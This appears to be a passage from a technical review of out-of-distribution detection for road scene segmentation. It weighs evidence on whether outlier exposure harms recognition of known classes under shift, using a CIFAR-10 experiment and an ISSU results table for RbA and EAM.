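Outlier exposure could also make a network worse at recognising known objects in unfamiliar conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two small ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested both on images of the same classes with a changed appearance. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these images by over 10%. Li and colleagues explain that the network learns to be uncertain about many inputs, which can include unusual images of things it should recognise.

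The same could happen on a street, where a network trained to have low confidence on strange objects might also have low confidence on a car in fog. Maximised entropy seems most exposed to this risk because it uses the same kind of loss as the classifier in that experiment.

However, ISSU directly tests two mask transformers, and neither shows the loss. The table gives mIoU on the known classes in India after training on Cityscapes.

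| Method | Static, without negatives | Static, with negatives | Dashcam, without negatives | Dashcam, with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 57.2 | 57.5 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| EAM | 65.6 | 66.8 | 56.0 | 57.3 |

Accuracy rises slightly in all four comparisons. EAM's results are more reliable, because the same source lists identical accuracy for PEBAL and RbA with negatives, even though the two train with different losses. The small gains may come from the extra fine-tuning or, for EAM, from more varied street scenes, so they don't show that negatives improve recognition.

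There are good reasons why road methods might avoid the problem. Both networks had already learned the street classes before they trained on negatives, and their losses train regions to avoid foreign objects instead of pushing all class probabilities towards equality. RbA also changes only its last layers. Methods that leave the segmenter frozen, such as UEM, can't lose accuracy this way. The 10% loss is therefore a reason to test maximised entropy and similar methods on unfamiliar roads, but not a good estimate of how much accuracy a modern road segmenter loses through outlier exposure.
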